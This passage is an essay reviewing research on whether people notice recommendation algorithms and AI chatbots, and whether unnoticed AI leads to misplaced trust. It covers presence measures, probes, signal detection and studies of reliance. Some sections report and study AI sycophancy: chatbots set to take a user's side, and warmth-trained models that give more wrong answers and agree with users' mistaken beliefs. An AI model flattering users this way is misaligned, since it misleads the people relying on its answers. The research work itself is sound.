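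Other surveys cover how a single platform works. *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018) reports a Pew Research Center survey from the early summer of 2018, in which 53% of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand well why certain posts appeared in their feed. Someone could give that answer and still know that Facebook ranks posts. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to change their recommendations. Nieman Lab described another in which 70.5% of Twitter users, but only 54% of people who didn't use Twitter, knew that algorithms determine the news stories on Facebook.

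Awareness is also uneven within countries. *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?* (Eder and Sehl, 2025) reports a January 2021 survey of 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom about personalized news. Awareness differed by age, gender, political interest and platform. The survey predates the European Union's rules requiring platforms to explain their recommendations, so its results may be out of date. A survey of 1,213 Czechs, which Reporterzy.info covered in *Algorithmic personalization study*, also found differences by age and education.

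In the German test, awareness correlated with education at 0.33 but with daily hours online at only 0.09, so people seem to learn very little about algorithms from spending time online. This is in some tension with Eslami and colleagues' finding that the heaviest Facebook users all knew about the filter, though opening one app 20 times a day isn't the same as spending hours online. The German result deserves more weight because its sample was 26 times as large.

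Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people, many of whom felt unaware of how algorithms decide what they see. Euroconsumers' *Designing a digital world for minors* (2025) describes a consumer organization's 2025 survey of 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Poland. According to the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)*, 42% of them reported not noticing that algorithms were shaping their feeds.

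The 42% figure is hard to interpret because a respondent who had never heard of the ranking and one who knows about it but forgets while scrolling could both have said that they don't notice. In the same survey, 57% said that algorithms made them spend more time online than they intended, an effect that users can't easily judge for themselves.

A guest on the Reuters Institute's podcast about its *Digital News Report 2026* said that 10% of the people surveyed worldwide had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week. This counts people who knew they were using one. A similar question about AI summaries in search would miss anyone who read a summary at the top of the page and thought it was an extract from a website. To find those people, researchers could show respondents a search page and ask where each part came from, much as Eslami and colleagues found out about the filter through Sarah's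 story.

### Saying you know

*Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement of Algorithmic Awareness in Social Research* reviews the problems with having people rate their own awareness. Some people are overconfident, and others give the answer that makes them look good, since few people want to admit that an app has been choosing their news without their knowledge. For both reasons, self-ratings can differ from how people would score on a test.

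Wording also affects people's scores. The 230 Spotify users in Schrills and colleagues' study also completed a plain-language version of the scale, with statements such as "I understand what the system does with the information." Each version was highly internally consistent, but the two correlated at only 0.52, so they shared about 27% of their variation. The plain version has more statements beginning with "I", and its scores were more closely related to how much people liked technology. Schrills and colleagues suspect that people answering it were partly describing themselves instead of Spotify.

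They suggest making use of this weakness by comparing people's ratings of their own understanding with their performance. If an explanation makes users feel they understand a system but they predict its output no better than before, it has given them false confidence. This comparison seems the best use for a self-rating, and it would work for the "why am I seeing this?" notes that some platforms attach to posts.

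People can also know more than they claim. Someone who has never used the word "algorithm" may still understand that lingering on a cat video leads to more cat videos. Felaco (2025), in *Making Sense of Algorithm*, therefore left the word out. He gave 50 Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26 five short stories about other people, such as Luca, a vet who usually watches videos about animal care and starts getting different ones. Participants said whether this had ever happened to them and what the character should do. Talking about a character may also make it easier for participants to admit ignorance.

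Felaco found that unexpected results made people more aware of the algorithm, as we would expect if a badly chosen video causes a break in presence. But he relied on participants' memories of such moments rather than observing them. The participants had also volunteered by answering a post on TikTok, so they may have been unusually interested in how the app works.

### Full marks and an hour of scrolling

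Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister takes all three questionnaires at lunchtime. She rates herself "completely aware" of all 13 statements about media algorithms, answers all 22 literacy questions correctly, and gives Instagram the top rating on all six items about information processing. Her answers are sincere, because she has read Meta's description of how it ranks videos.

That evening she opens Instagram, meaning to spend ten minutes, and stays for an hour. At half a minute each, she watches about 120 videos, all chosen by the software. She thinks about her sister, a recipe, and whether it's too late to phone, but never about the ranking. If she retook the questionnaires at midnight, she would still get full marks, because she hasn't forgotten anything she knew at lunch.

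A good test of knowledge gives the same result when someone takes it twice, so it can't track a user's awareness, which can come and go between one video and the next.

The 1,041 Germans who completed the algorithm literacy scale also rated statements such as "I have often thought about how algorithms influence my internet use". These ratings correlated with awareness at 0.41 and with knowledge at 0.36, which means they shared about 17% and 13% of their variance. People who knew more about algorithms tended to say they thought about them more, but many who knew a lot probably seldom thought about them. The statements also don't distinguish people who think about algorithms while scrolling from people who do so only when reading about them in a newspaper.

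People can't keep in mind a ranking they have never heard of, so the number who know about it is an upper limit on the number who notice it. In Eslami and colleagues' study, only 15 of the 40 participants knew about the filter, so at most 15 could have been thinking about it as they read their feeds. This limit becomes less informative as awareness spreads. If 95% of a platform's users know about its ranking, the share who have it in mind at any moment could be anything from zero to 95%.

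## Measuring noticing without asking directly

To find out where in that range the truth lies, researchers need to know what people are thinking about while they scroll or chat. They can't ask directly, because the question would remind people of the software.

Waterworth and Waterworth suggested a way around this for presence. Researchers should ask for something that people can report only if they experienced the illusion, instead of asking whether they experienced it. Their model was a test for synesthesia, in which some people see numbers as colored. The test hides a triangle of 2s in a field of 5s, all printed in black. Most people take a long time to find the triangle, but someone who sees 2s as red and 5s as green spots it at once, and nobody can fake this. Nobody seems to have devised such a clean test for noticing an AI, but several rougher methods exist, most of them from virtual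 reality.

### Reporting the moment of noticing

People can report a break in presence, when they notice the technology again, more easily than they can report not noticing it. Slater and Steed (2000) therefore built a "virtual presence counter" in which people doing a task in virtual reality signaled whenever they felt they had gone from the virtual world back to the real one. They couldn't report the opposite change, because reporting that they had stopped thinking about the headset would make them think about it. The instruction to report breaks also keeps the technology in people's minds.

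Rivière, Malo and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a BIP?*, gave no such instruction. They sent 14 people up a virtual skyscraper to cross a plank between two platforms, without telling them the study was about breaks. A real plank lay on the laboratory floor under the virtual one. During the session, the experimenters played four seconds of "I Will Survive" in the room, removed the real plank, and knocked on the door and called the participant's name. Trained interviewers then helped participants relive particular moments in detail, and the researchers discarded statements that sounded like later theories rather than memories.

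The interviews revealed 57 breaks. The planned disturbances caused 37, and the other 20 arose on their own, so counting only reactions to the planned disturbances would have missed more than a third. In 36 of the breaks, people thought about what was happening, for example by working out who was knocking. In a handful, they registered the disturbance and carried on without thinking about it further, and it's hard to say whether they would have pressed a button.

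One participant heard a song from the real room but assumed that it came from a radio inside the virtual world, so the sound didn't make her aware of the real room. Rivière and colleagues therefore define a break by conscious awareness of the technology or the outside world, whereas Slater and Steed had defined it by how people respond. The difference would matter on a feed too. The woman who quarreled with her sister might frown at an irrelevant video but assume that a friend had shared it. Her frown then wouldn't mean that she had thought of the ranking.

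Interviews can't recover breaks that people have forgotten. The laboratory also adds a reminder that is missing when people watch Instagram at home, since 13 of the 14 participants described being aware during a break that they were in an experiment.

### From breaks to minutes

Slater and Steed used a *two-state Markov chain* to estimate how long people spent unaware of the technology, which the number of breaks doesn't show. They divided a session into short steps and assumed that a person is either present or not at each step, and that the chance of switching depends only on the person's current state.

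The same model works for an AI. Suppose that a user who is noticing the AI stops noticing with probability *p* in any given minute, and that one who isn't noticing it starts again with probability *q*. In the long run the switches in each direction balance. If *u* is the share of time that the AI goes unnoticed, then

(1 − u) × p = u × q, so u = p / (p + q)

If, for illustration, *p* were 0.5 and *q* were 0.05, the unnoticed share would be 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. Spells of noticing would last two minutes on average and spells of not noticing 20 minutes, so the user would have the AI in mind for about five and a half minutes of an hour's use.

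Now suppose a notice appears that she can't ignore. She has the AI in mind for certain in that minute, but the chance falls to 50% in the next minute, 28% in the one after and 17% in the one after that, on its way back down to the usual 9%. Adding up the excess over 9% gives the extra time that the notice buys:

u / (p + q) = 0.91 / 0.55 ≈ 1.65 minutes

One forced reminder therefore raises her total for the hour from about 5.5 minutes to about 7.1. Even if she had definitely not been thinking about the AI when the reminder appeared, it would add only 1.8 minutes. Real values of *p* and *q* could be very different, but the effect of any reminder will fade quickly if people readily stop noticing.

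Estimating *p* and *q* is the hard part. With these numbers, the user would report about 2.7 breaks an hour (60 × 0.91 × 0.05). If the values were swapped, with *p* at 0.05 and *q* at 0.5, she would notice the AI 91% of the time but still report about 2.7 breaks an hour. Researchers can't use a count of breaks to distinguish these two users unless they assume something about how soon people stop noticing again. In virtual reality, they can fairly safely assume that people do so quickly, because people have a task to get back to. Rivière and colleagues' participants made some effort to return to the virtual world in 28 of the 36 breaks they thought about. A chatbot user, however, has no particular reason to try to forget the AI.

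The model also simplifies how people notice. Some of Rivière and colleagues' participants felt "in between two worlds", which a two-state model can't represent. Rivière and colleagues also cite an experiment on video games in which the time players took to recover from a break varied. With a chatbot, *q* would presumably jump after an absurd answer and stay low through an hour of sensible ones.

### Reaction times

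People have limited attention, so someone absorbed in a film should be slower to respond to anything else. Researchers can therefore measure absorption by timing responses instead of asking about it. Bracken, Pettey and Wu (2014), in *Revisiting the use of secondary task reaction time measures in telepresence research*, showed 120 students ten minutes of the thriller *Ronin* and had them press a key whenever they heard a trumpet, which sounded 12 times. Reaction times correlated at 0.30 with how immersed the students said they had been, so the two shared 9% of their variation. Reaction times did not correlate significantly with whether students felt they were inside the scene or found it realistic.

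Even the direction of the link between immersion and reaction time is unclear. The paper reports that immersed viewers reacted more slowly, but its correlations between reaction time and the individual immersion questions are all negative, which would normally mean that more immersed viewers reacted faster. The researchers also excluded 11 students who never pressed the key and who may have been the most absorbed.

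A later test found no clear link either. *Considerations when trying to quantify immersion with secondary tasks* (2024) describes 41 people who meditated once with a headset and once in front of an ordinary screen, while a device near the collarbone buzzed every few seconds. With the headset, they reported more presence and responded slightly less well to the buzzes, but the difference in responses could easily have been due to chance.

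The main problem with this method is that a chatbot user can be absorbed in a conversation and still have the AI in mind, and better experiments wouldn't fix that. A closer test might measure how quickly she recognizes words such as "algorithm" on the screen, since people usually recognize a word faster when they already have the subject in mind. The words could remind her of the AI, though, so researchers could use only her first few responses.

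### Pulse, sweat and brain waves

When something new catches a person's attention, their palms sweat slightly and their heart rate changes. Psychologists call this automatic reaction an *orienting response*, and researchers can record it without asking the person anything.

Huber, Holl and colleagues tested whether such signals can detect breaks in presence. They had 69 people play a modified video game and react to sounds, some of which belonged to the story and some of which didn't. The players reacted equally fast to both kinds. Both also triggered orienting responses, but the responses to the story's sounds were stronger. The signals therefore showed that a sound had caught someone's attention, but not that it had reminded them they were playing a game.

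Heart rate and sweat also respond mainly to strong stimuli, as Center, Pouke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Body Ownership Affects the Processing of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Virtual Reality*. Someone can feel fully present in a dull virtual room and show no bodily sign of it. The researchers instead used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, while participants played a slingshot game in virtual reality. On a minority of shots, the ball froze as the player released it, which was meant to break presence. They aligned the recordings to the moment of release and compared the brain's average responses to frozen and normal shots. As predicted, different parts of the response were sensitive to different features of the experiment, including whether the player had a realistic virtual body.

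Many earlier EEG studies measured presence less directly, according to the review *Questionnaire Measures and Physiological Correlates of Presence*. Researchers played a series of identical tones with an occasional different one, and used the brain's response to the different tone to judge how much attention people were paying to the outside world. Center and colleagues object that attention isn't the same as presence, since people can feel they are in a place without paying attention to it.

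EEG could show that a reader was surprised when a chatbot contradicted itself. But a contradictory letter from her sister would also surprise her, so researchers would still not know whether she had thought about the software. EEG also would not record any surprise when a chatbot smoothly takes her side, because nothing surprising happens.

### A mouse that stops obeying

In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) tested Heidegger's account of broken tools by tracking people's hand movements. Six students counted backwards by three while using a computer mouse to herd a dot that kept moving away from the pointer. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around for three seconds and then worked normally again.

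Dotov and colleagues expected each movement of a skilled hand to depend partly on movements well before it. To measure this, they turned the hand's accelerations into a running total and cut it into blocks of *n* readings. They removed the straight-line trend from each block and calculated the typical size of the fluctuations that remained, F(n). They then repeated this with blocks of other lengths. The fluctuations grow with the length of the block roughly as

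F(n) ∝ n^α

If each movement is unrelated to earlier ones, α is 0.5. A higher α means movements are related over longer stretches. α was clearly above 0.5 before and after the disturbance, but only just above 0.5 during it. Dotov and colleagues took the high values as a sign that hand and mouse were working as a single system, which the disturbance had partly broken up.

Their second experiment looked at attention. Thirteen people did the same task while counting down from 400, and this time the mouse malfunctioned for six seconds. The researchers dropped four of them, including two who stopped counting during the fault and forgot to resume. The other nine counted much more slowly during the fault and then recovered.

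This fits Heidegger's account, but Dotov and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked attention only indirectly. A jumpy pointer makes the game harder, which would slow anyone's counting whether or not they were thinking about the mouse. The jumpy pointer also makes the hand jerk, which could change α with no change in awareness.

A year later Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, conceded that a high α wasn't enough to show that hand and mouse formed a single system. They reanalyzed the movements with a method that allows for a range of exponents instead of one. The range was widest before the fault, at 0.236, and narrowed to 0.202 during it, as they had predicted. But it stayed narrow afterwards, at 0.199, although people in the other experiment had gone back to counting at their normal speed. Nie and colleagues suggest that the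 task was tiring. The mismatch also makes it doubtful that both measures track when people stop noticing the mouse again.

*Dynamical Measures of Control*, a web page on later work of this kind, explains that these methods appeal to researchers because they often need only the input a computer already receives from its mouse or keyboard. A researcher could try them on scrolling or typing without interrupting anyone. They would probably detect a frozen screen or a sticking key, but not what a smoothly working feed favors.

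### Asking at random moments

Psychologists who study daydreaming often interrupt people at random and ask what was on their minds. In a study of feeds, the screen could freeze and display the question "What were you thinking about just before this?" The user would choose from a list that included the video itself, something they had to do later, and why the app was showing them this. The question comes too late to change what they were thinking, and they have to remember only the last few seconds.

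The list mentions the app's choices, so only the first probe can test whether a user was thinking about them without being prompted. Probing many people once is therefore better than probing a few people many times. If 40 out of 400 people had the ranking in mind, researchers could estimate the share at 10%, give or take about three percentage points.

A second probe can still be useful because the first one reminds people of the AI. Suppose 91% of people weren't thinking about the AI at the first probe, and half have stopped thinking about it when researchers ask again a minute later. Then *p* is 0.5, and the formula for the unnoticed share gives a *q* of about 0.05. Together, the two probes provide estimates of both *p* and *q*, which a count of breaks can't. But the estimate of *p* may be too low, because people who have just answered one question will probably be waiting for another.

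Probes depend on people answering honestly and being able to put a passing thought into words. Some will choose "why the app was showing me this" because it sounds intelligent. Rivière and colleagues object that probes interrupt what people are doing. This objection is especially serious for feeds, where a pause might end the state researchers want to study.

### Asking afterwards, from open to pointed

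Researchers can leave the session alone and save their questions for the end, as long as they start with ones that give nothing away. If they had set a chatbot to take the woman's side against her sister, they might ask her:

1. What did you think of the conversation?
2. Did anything about the answers seem odd?
3. Did the chatbot favor either of you?
4. We set it to take your side. Did you suspect that?

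The researchers record the earliest question at which she mentions the favoritism, and don't let her change her earlier answers. If she brings it up at the first or second question, she probably noticed it without their help. A yes to the fourth question is very weak evidence that she noticed, because people who have just learned something often feel that they knew it all along.

Silence is also hard to interpret. She might not mention the favoritism at first because she thinks it is obvious, or because she assumes the researchers want to hear about her sister. Rivière and colleagues note that people in ordinary interviews tend to explain their experiences instead of describing them. If she says "I suppose I knew it would agree with me," she could be remembering what she noticed or making a reasonable guess about chatbots.

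The nearest example in presence research is *Temporal and Spatial Variations in Presence* (Garau, Friedman and colleagues, 2008), which reports interviews with people who had spent about five minutes in a virtual bar. The display had turned white four times, for two seconds each. Participants also drew a graph of how their sense of presence had risen and fallen. Researchers could compare such a graph with the times of the whiteouts. They can't check a chatbot user's memory this way, because a slant that runs through every answer doesn't begin at any particular moment.

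### The people nobody steered

Suppose researchers set a chatbot to steer its users toward a conclusion, and 40% of the users later say that it steered them. If 30% of people who used an ordinary chatbot say the same, most of the 40% may be expressing a general suspicion of AI rather than reporting something they noticed.

*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general readiness to say yes. It treats the 40% as hits and the 30% as false alarms, and calculates sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

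d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is −0.25 for 40% and −0.52 for 30%, so d′ is only about 0.27. A d′ of zero would mean steered and unsteered users were equally likely to say yes. At 0.27, if researchers repeatedly picked one user from each group at random, the steered user would be the more suspicious in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

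A control group has to be fairly large to be useful. With 100 people in each group, a gap between 40% and 30% could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 360 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Calculating d′ assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. Because each person gives only one answer, d′ describes the groups and can't identify which users noticed. It also doesn't show whether people noticed during the conversation or only worked it out when asked.

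A control group is even more important for measuring whether people notice an AI's effect on them, because nobody can observe what they would have thought otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people discuss a quarrel with a chatbot that takes their side, and afterward their average certainty that they were right is 70 out of 100. On average, they guess that an even-handed chatbot would have left them at 68. If people randomly assigned to an even-handed chatbot average 60, the favoritism added ten points and users noticed two of them. Because these are averages, some individuals may still have judged the effect correctly.

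### Putting the methods together

The best method depends on which of the four things a user may have failed to notice.

| What goes unnoticed | Most suitable method | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Have an AI answer some people and a human answer others, ask everyone who replied, and calculate d′ | Whether they had wondered before the question |
| **Operation** | Probe each person at one random moment, and again shortly afterwards | Whether they had a thought too faint to report |
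| **Direction** | Move from open to pointed questions, and compare with people nobody steered | Whether they noticed while reading or only in hindsight |
| **Effect** | Compare people's guesses about their own change with a control group | Which individuals misjudged it |

A single study could cover everything except whether people notice the AI's existence, which requires participants who haven't been told whether they are talking to an AI. Researchers might recruit 1,600 adults who are in the middle of a real quarrel and tell them all that they will discuss it with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Half would get a chatbot that takes their side, and half would get an even-handed one. In each half, 400 people would get a probe at a random moment and 400 would get none.

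Afterwards, everyone would rate how sure they were that they were right and guess what they would have said after talking to the other kind of chatbot. The open and pointed questions would come last. Researchers would calculate d′ only from the 800 people who got no probe, since a probe might make the others more suspicious. The researchers should then explain the favoritism to the people it affected and offer them an even-handed answer.

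Such a study could also test whether noticing an AI weakens its influence. Researchers assign the probes at random, and a probe brings the AI to mind. If noticing protects people, those who got a probe should end up less sure of themselves than those who talked to the same flattering chatbot without one. Comparing people who had the AI in mind at the probe with people who didn't wouldn't be enough, because skeptical people may both think about the AI more and change their minds less.

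If the invented numbers for *p* and *q* were right, though, people would have the AI in mind for about 1.8 of the 20 minutes without a probe, and for at most 3.5 with one. The probe might then fail to change anyone's views because its effect on noticing is brief. To rule this out, researchers could remind another group about the AI just before the final rating, so that most would still have it in mind as they answered.

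## Whether unnoticed AI leads to misplaced trust

If Susser and colleagues are right, people who stop noticing an AI will trust it too much. To test this, researchers need to measure both noticing and misplaced trust. They have a good measure of misplaced trust, but many studies use simple trust ratings instead.

### Following good and bad advice

*Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) defines trust in a chatbot as a willingness to accept and act on its answers without checking them. Reliance is what people do, which can differ from what they say about trust. The paper cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two-thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

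Researchers measure calibration by giving people a mix of correct and wrong advice and comparing how often they follow each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Well-calibrated people rarely do either.

Suppose people follow 90% of a chatbot's correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. Its designers then make the interface friendlier, and the figures rise to 95% and 85%, which halves the gap to 10 points. A trust rating would probably go up, but it would probably also go up if the figures had moved to 98% and 70%, a gap of 28 points. The rating alone can't show whether people have become better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

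The gap also has a weakness, because it has to shrink as both figures approach 100%. The sensitivity measure d′ allows for this. In the example, d′ falls from 0.76 to 0.61, so people have lost about a fifth of their ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart, rather than half.

Whether the friendlier interface leaves people worse off depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose every question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. If *a* is the share of the chatbot's advice that is correct, the share of questions people get right is:

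Old interface: 0.90a + 0.30(1 − a)

Friendlier interface: 0.95a + 0.15(1 − a)

The two are equal when *a* is 0.75. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the friendlier interface raises people's scores from 84% to 87%, even though they become worse at spotting its errors. If it is right only 60% of the time, their scores fall from 66% to 63%.

People sometimes agree with advice because they already held the same view, not because they relied on it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) has people answer each question alone, see a language model's advice and then answer again, so researchers can see whether the advice changed their answers.

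None of this works directly for the woman who asked a chatbot about the quarrel with her sister, because nobody has a set of correct answers for family quarrels. Researchers would have to compare a flattering chatbot with an even-handed one instead.

### How people treat wrong answers

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* uses the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI's answer replace one's own thinking. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, 359 people in one of their experiments followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These figures cover only questions on which people used the chatbot, and they may have used it mostly when they were unsure. But they presumably knew they were using a chatbot, so failing to notice the AI would not explain why they followed so much of its wrong advice.

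Designers can easily increase reliance without improving people's judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares several ways of presenting an AI's advice. From one presentation to another, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The gap between the two shares barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Conversely, a warning that lowers trust ratings could make people reject good advice along with bad.

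In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn which assistants deserve trust. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the model's record affected participants' trust.

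When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, they followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive. Participants started out fairly willing to follow the model and became less willing only when they saw that it was wrong.

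The questions were hard enough that students answering alone in an earlier trial got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. People who can't judge an answer need some other way to find out that it's wrong, and thinking about the AI doesn't give them one. The woman with the quarrel is in a similar position to the participants who got no feedback. She might eventually learn something from her sister's reaction, but by then she may have acted on several more of the chatbot's answers.

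### A humanlike presenter under an AI label

If people misplace their trust when they forget they are dealing with a machine, we might expect a more humanlike machine to increase trust. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested this with 536 people in China. Each watched a short video in which a computer-generated woman gave advice about sleep and paused for viewers to choose between two buttons. Some viewers saw a stylized figure who mostly kept her arms at her sides, while the others saw a more realistic one who gestured, introduced herself as an AI and addressed them directly. Both versions gave the same advice and kept an "AI-generated" label on the screen.

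The realistic presenter clearly increased social presence, by 0.475 on a standardized scale. Its direct effect on trust in the information was −0.041, which was not statistically significant. But Huo and colleagues also found a significant indirect effect of 0.203, along this path:

realistic presenter → social presence → credibility of the presenter → trust in the information

Researchers estimate an indirect effect by measuring the strength of each link and multiplying those strengths. The direct effect is the rest of the presenter's effect on trust. Even if the direct effect is near zero, the presenter could have raised trust through social presence and credibility.

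Huo and colleagues randomly assigned people to presenters, so the presenter probably did cause the difference in social presence. But viewers rated her social presence, her credibility and the information in one questionnaire after the video, so the links among these ratings are only correlations. Someone who already thought the sleep advice was sound may have rated the presenter as credible for that reason, and felt warmer toward her too. Or people who like AI may have given high ratings to everything. Either would produce the same correlations even if social presence had no effect on trust, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

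Simply comparing average trust between the two groups would be more informative about cause. Because presenters were assigned at random, any reliable difference would be an effect of the video people saw. It still wouldn't be clear which feature was responsible, since the realistic version differed in several ways and ran about 28 seconds longer. To test whether the presenter's credibility affects trust, researchers would have to change it separately, perhaps by varying whether a hospital endorsed her, and measure whether trust changed too.

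Even good evidence of an effect on trust wouldn't show that the trust was misplaced. Both groups heard the same advice, and no version included errors for viewers to catch. If the advice was sound, a presenter who made viewers trust it more may have helped them.

### Five days with a chatbot

A single video may be too short to change anyone's trust. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for about five minutes each evening over five days. They also spent five evenings journaling, and about half did this first.

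Participants rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the week of chatting and 51.6 after the week of journaling. Their trust in AI was almost the same, at 3.30 and 3.25 out of 5. They saw AI as more alive after chatting, but no more intelligent or likeable. Apparently people can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking its answers are more accurate.

Ho and colleagues didn't measure the students' views beforehand, so "higher" means higher than after journaling. Five minutes a day is also very little. The trust questions were about AI in general, with statements such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A student might reject that statement and still follow ChatGPT's advice about a friend. The study is decent evidence that perceived empathy and stated trust don't always go together, but it can't show whether the students relied on ChatGPT sensibly.

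Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a much larger study at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days getting advice from a chatbot about relationships, including how to repair strained ones. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a summary of an intake survey, and a third group's had no personal information.

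Each day, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. The increases were small, at roughly 0.15 points a day for closeness and competence and 0.08 for willingness to take advice. Personalization contributed little to these increases. After the first conversation, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to take advice than people with the plain one.

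The plain chatbot kept no memory from one day to the next, so it was presumably no better on Friday than on Monday, and people rated its answers as no more appropriate over the week. The rise in perceived competence could therefore reflect misplaced trust. But some people may have expected too little of the chatbot at first and corrected their view with experience, or learned to ask it better questions. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what rating would have been accurate.

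One task in the study comes close to measuring calibration. On the last day, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household item, some plausible and some impossible, and people believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Neither type of personalization made people accept more impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than people with the plain chatbot, so if anything their reliance was better placed. But the result was exploratory and may not hold up. People also did the task only once, so it can't show whether five days of use had made them more or less discerning.

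### Warmth without accuracy

Two experiments by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang separate warmth from the content of the advice. One of them, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), gave 407 people in the UK a story about a city threatened by floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier system, and an AI assistant argued that they were exaggerating. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and either tailored its explanations to the person's work and hobbies or didn't. The warm version added emojis and praise such as "Great question".

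Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed trust or people's decisions about the money. The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to side with the assistant, even though they gave its competence lower trust ratings. This is another reason not to substitute trust ratings for observing what people do.

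A few emojis may have been too weak a test, because people already found the neutral assistant fairly warm, at 4.49 out of 7. The story also had no right answer, so the experiment can show influence but not misplaced trust.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six quiz questions with known right answers and a chatbot that was correct on three of them. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the right answer was the Champawat tigress. People could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

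People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The researchers think warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when they are uncertain. Their agreement is better evidence of misplaced trust than any rating, because everyone could check the answers and the researchers knew which ones were wrong. In the flood experiment, however, warmth made no difference to decisions. Perhaps warmth matters more when people are trying to get a fact right than when they are judging a made-up budget, but one experiment of each kind is too little evidence to tell.

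In both experiments, the researchers controlled what the chatbot said so that only its tone would differ. Companies may change a chatbot's tone and content at the same time. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on conversations rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They tested the models on trivia, common myths, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

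The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The difference was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability, so a company that ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

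Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to be cold and direct, to check whether retraining of any kind would reduce accuracy. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy.

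No users took part in these tests, but the results change the calculation for the friendlier interface. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, that interface raised people's scores slightly, from 78% to 79%. If the training that made the chatbot friendlier also cut its accuracy to 73%, people would be relying more on a less accurate chatbot, and their scores would fall to about 73%. The woman who is upset about her sister may be particularly at risk, since the warm models did worst in the sadness condition.

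### When not checking makes sense

A defender of unnoticed tools can accept all these results and reply that relying on a system without thinking about it is justified if the system is reliable, as with Otto's notebook. Jaidka and Cai agree that it is normal for people to trust things they can't verify, such as medicines and airplanes.

Shaw and Nave's experiments lend the reply some support. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of questions right without help, 71% when the AI was correct and 31% when it was wrong. If people kept following the AI at the same rate, its users would do better than people working alone as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time:

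0.71a + 0.31(1 − a) = 0.46, so a = 0.375

Many chatbots would meet that standard on many subjects. People may also weigh the risks more sensibly than talk of blind trust suggests. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), based on observations of people using conversational AI, found that they were weighing what it let them do against the consequences of an error, more than deciding whether to trust it.

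The reply holds for systems with a known record. But airplane passengers rely on regulators and mechanics to inspect the plane for them. Jaidka and Cai argue that trust in chatbots has no comparable backing, because the fluency and confidence that persuade people come from the same system as the answer. Users rarely look further. Jaidka and Cai cite a study of 900 American adults in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked one of its sources in only 1% of visits.

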